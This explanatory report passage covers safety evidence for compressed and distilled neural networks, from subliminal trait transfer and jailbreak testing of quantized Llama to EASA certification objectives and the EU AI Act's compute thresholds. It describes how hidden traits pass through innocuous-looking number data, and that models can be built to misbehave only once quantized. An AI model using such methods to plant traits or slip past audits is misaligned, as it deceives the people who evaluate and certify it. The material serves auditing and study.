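Traits can also pass through data that appears unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025.

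1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes names cats far more often than before, although no reader could find a reference to cats in the training data. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

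The effect is fragile, however. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. It was weak when the correction was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect is therefore less of a worry for distillation that trains all of a student's weights, though Cloud and colleagues also saw it in models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. The experiments with copies of one model are little evidence about a smaller student with a different architecture.

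Testing the student for the teacher's known traits may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of students usually test whether they kept the teacher's skills, without checking what else they acquired.

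### What a test result can support

Testing a model gives an estimate, with an error range, of how often the tested version replies harmfully to prompts like those in the test. If it gives no harmful reply to 400 randomly chosen prompts, its true rate of harmful replies on such prompts is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. A million similar prompts could still produce about 7,500 harmful replies. Like the earlier guarantees that cover most inputs, this estimate gives no protection against someone who searches for the exceptions.

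Running both versions on the same prompts makes a comparison more precise. In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of the 400 prompts worked only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit version. The difference is 10.3 points, with a margin of error of about four points. Using a separate set of 400 prompts for each version would have given a margin of about seven points. Reducing the margin to one point would require running roughly 6,400 prompts on both versions, more than any of these refusal tests used for a single model.

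The estimate applies only to the kind of prompt and the version of the model that were tested. The same 4-bit Llama matched its original when Kaya supplied the start of the reply but differed by ten points on jailbreaks, so an auditor who ran only one of these tests would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it was. A clean audit of the original also doesn't show that the compressed version is safe, because someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

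Even the same compressed model can behave differently from one run to the next. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit quantization method that rounds values differently depending on which prompts the computer processes together. In each of six models, regrouping the prompts changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization had.

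## What do certification rules ask of a compressed model?

Under European aviation guidance, which isn't binding yet, a company that compresses a neural network for use in an aircraft must provide new evidence that compression preserved the properties verified on the original. If compression changes the network's behaviour, the company must also repeat the checks that follow training. The guidance sets no numerical limit on how far the two networks' outputs may differ. It applies only to aviation, and cars and medical devices have their own rules.

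### Draft guidance and an unfinished standard

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA calls these a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but it can already refer to them in individual certification projects. Formal rules may follow, as EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA names Issue 02 as the basis for this rulemaking in its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

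Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA doesn't yet accept networks that keep learning in service. A policy trained to imitate a table, like the ACAS Xu networks, fits this scope if a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Policies trained by reinforcement learning are outside the scope because EASA (2026) added that technique only in Proposed Issue 03, along with automation that runs without a person present. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

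Companies are also waiting for an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983 (previously AS6983), which EASA expects to use when it specifies the accepted ways of meeting its objectives. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies developing it, were aiming to publish in June 2026. However, a EUROCAE committee page gives a target of 31 December 2026, and Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026.

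### One network to train and another to fly

Aircraft engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and then back up, verifying each level. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and the aviation AI company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version for machine learning, with two rounds of building and verification.

1. Set the requirements and define the conditions in which the network must work, such as distances, speeds or weather.
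2. Collect and check the data, choose a type of network and train it.
3. Verify the trained model on test data that played no part in training.
4. Turn the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.
5. Verify the inference model, first by itself and then together with the sensors and other equipment.
6. Confirm that the data and the checks were complete, and verify the finished component against its requirements.

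A certificate from step 3 therefore concerns a different network from the one that flies.

The operating conditions from step 1 serve as the certified region. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within them, which is useful because the certificate's proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region. Compression doesn't change the region, so the monitor can stay as it is.

### Two routes for an 8-bit policy

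Suppose a company has verified a collision-avoidance policy in 32-bit arithmetic and then quantizes it to 8 bits for an onboard computer. EASA provides two routes, depending on whether quantization changes the policy's behaviour.

If it does, the change belongs in step 2. Objective LM-06, which lists pruning and quantization as examples, requires the company to document optimisations that may affect behaviour and assess their impact. The 8-bit network then goes through step 3 as the trained model. The company can keep its requirements and data, but its tests and proofs of the 32-bit network do not verify the 8-bit one.

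If the behaviour stays the same, the company can quantize in step 4 and keep its results from step 3. The optimisations EASA allows in step 4 include the choice of arithmetic, and its example is fixed-point numbers. Many 8-bit networks use fixed-point numbers, so quantization can fall under either route.

Which one applies depends largely on the company's own tolerance, meaning how far it allows the inference model's outputs to differ from the trained model's. The company has to state this limit before step 4. EASA's objective gives no figure and doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average or the largest difference.

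This detail matters for a certificate because the margin condition needs a limit on the largest difference, not the average. With a loose enough tolerance, a company could call an 8-bit network unchanged and take the easier route even if some of its certificates had become false.

EASA's other example of an allowed optimisation is Winograd algorithms, which compute a convolution with fewer multiplications. In exact arithmetic they give the same result as the ordinary method, but on a real device they round differently, so they need a tolerance as well.

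### What the company has to show again

Even on the easier route, the company can't simply reuse the results from step 3. EASA requires it to list the properties that the implementation should preserve and verify that no conversion or optimisation has harmed them. This objective, IMP-06, is the closest to a requirement that a certificate survive compression. EASA expects meeting it to require special methods such as formal verification.

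The agency's general description of this stage is less strict. One of its examples is running the same test data and getting the same results, which would be much weaker evidence because it covers only those inputs. To keep a formal certificate, a company needs either a proved bound on how far the compressed model's outputs can differ from the original's or a new proof for the compressed model.

The company also has to test the inference model itself:

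- It measures performance on the test data again and explains any difference from the trained model.
- It checks stability, meaning how the network responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise, across all the operating conditions.
- It checks robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and with inputs unlike the training data.
- It tests the network against its requirements on the target computer, and again with the real sensor connections.

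In EASA's terms, a local robustness certificate would mostly count as evidence of stability. But it covers only regions around particular inputs, while the stability objective covers the whole operating range. EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness objective, although it noted in 2024 that they seemed limited to local evaluations.

EASA lists adversarial cases among the robustness tests for the trained model, but not for the inference model. These cases include inputs that an optimisation program has found by searching for failures. Attacks found on the original network don't always work on its quantized version, so a company that wants to find the 8-bit policy's weaknesses should search for attacks on that policy directly.

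The company must also assess how differences between the training and onboard computers, such as different mathematical libraries, could affect the network. It can skip this analysis if it verifies all of the model's properties on the onboard computer, which gives it an incentive to verify the program that flies. Existing guidance covers several kinds of chip, but EASA states that graphics processors need guidance of their own, partly because their timing can vary from run to run.

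### Moving an approved policy to a smaller computer

A company may already have approval for a policy and want to run it on a different computer. EASA lists which objectives apply again in this case. The company can reuse its evidence for all 15 objectives on training and on verifying the trained model, but it has to repeat all 11 on implementing and verifying the inference model. (Updating the software used for training has a much larger effect, because all 15 learning objectives then apply again.)

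The company also has to show again that it meets the objectives on in-flight monitoring. One of them requires the system to report a confidence level for each output. If that level is based on the network's scores, quantization can change it even when the chosen action stays the same.

The list works well if the new computer can run the same 32-bit network. It is harder to apply if the new computer needs an 8-bit version, because LM-06, the objective on quantization, is among those where EASA expects no change. EASA also says, without explanation, that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". The safest reading is that a company can use this shortcut for a change of computer but not for a change in the network's behaviour.

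### Retraining, distillation and purchased networks

LM-06 covers only optimisations made after training. If engineers retrain a network after pruning it, the company should presumably treat it as a newly trained model. EASA treats transfer learning this way, applying all the learning and implementation objectives again when a company retrains an existing network for a new task.

A distilled student is also a newly trained network. EASA's closest guidance covers surrogate models, networks trained to imitate a slower, more accurate simulation. The company has to establish how accurate the original simulation is, then identify any extra uncertainty the network adds. If the network replaces the simulation completely, its accuracy should roughly match the simulation's credibility, or the company has to compensate for the difference.

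EASA allows the test data for a surrogate to come entirely from the original simulation. The equivalent for a student policy would be to test it only against the teacher's decisions. This would show where the student differs from the teacher, but not where both are wrong.

The table applies the guidance to different ways of changing a network. The last two rows are interpretations, because EASA doesn't mention either case in LM-06.

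| Change | Where it belongs | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | Step 4 | Proof or tests that behaviour is unchanged, plus tests of the inference model |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with outputs within the tolerance | Step 4 | Evidence that the listed properties survived, plus tests of the inference model |
| Quantization or pruning that changes behaviour | Step 2 | Verification of the compressed network as the trained model, then again as the inference model |
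| Pruning followed by retraining | Step 2 | The same, plus evidence about the new training |
| Distillation | Step 2 | The same, plus evidence about the teacher's accuracy |

A company can also buy a network that its supplier has already compressed and verified on some computer. EASA then drops most of the objectives for verifying the trained model but keeps those for the inference model. One of these, IMP-06, requires the buyer to show that compression preserved the network's properties. That could be difficult without the supplier's original network or detailed records, and EASA requires the buyer to assess beforehand whether the technical documentation is adequate.

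### How one kind of evidence fits the objectives

Christensen and colleagues worked out which of EASA's objectives their Safety Nets can help to meet. A Safety Net corrects a network's mistakes from a stored list, so its designers have to run the network on every point of a grid. Christensen and colleagues count this exhaustive check as evidence for 11 of those objectives.

One of them requires a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. A standard formula for this limit is

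√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of network, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.23 for d = 10,000 and 0.087 for d = 1,000. Simpler networks get tighter limits, and EASA mentions compression as one way to obtain them. But even the tighter limit would allow an error rate almost nine percentage points higher than in training. Checking every grid point is far better, because it leaves no unseen inputs on the grid and the gap there is exactly zero.

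The case for some other objectives is weaker. Christensen and colleagues treat the exhaustive check as evidence of stability, but it only shows that the system agrees with the original table at each point. A small sensor error can move the input to a neighbouring point where the table gives different advice. The designers could find out how often this happens by comparing the advice at neighbouring points in the same data.

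Their 11 objectives leave out the ones on quantization and pruning, on preserving properties during implementation, and on differences between computers. Quantizing the network after the check may introduce mistakes that aren't on the stored list. Running it on a different computer could also introduce such mistakes at points where two scores are nearly equal. Repeating the check with the final network on the final computer would address both problems. At the speeds measured on a desktop processor, this would take about 45 seconds for the horizontal system and half an hour for the vertical one. An onboard computer would probably need longer.

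Proposed Issue 03 would change some of these objectives. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits the generalisation objective into a limit calculated in advance and a check afterwards. The exhaustive check meets only the second part, because the formulas for calculating the limit are still too loose for large networks. The proposal also merges the stability and robustness objectives for the inference model.

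### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use a different criterion, the amount of computation used in training. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on their scope, which the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge dates to 18 July 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or before training if it can foresee reaching it.

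The 8-bit collision-avoidance policy is far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights trained on ten billion examples would need about 10¹⁵ operations, one ten-billionth of the threshold. The AI Act affects such a policy through the aviation rules that EASA is developing.

Quantizing a large language model doesn't reduce the computation already spent on training it, so a 4-bit version of a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the same training history as the original. Distillation is less clear-cut, because training the student may take far fewer operations than the threshold even if training the teacher took more. In that case, the student crosses the threshold only if the teacher's training counts towards its total.

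The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, including how many parameters and registered users it has. A smaller student has fewer parameters, but it could reach more users because it is cheaper to run. None of these criteria measures whether the compressed model still refuses the requests that the original refused in its safety audit.
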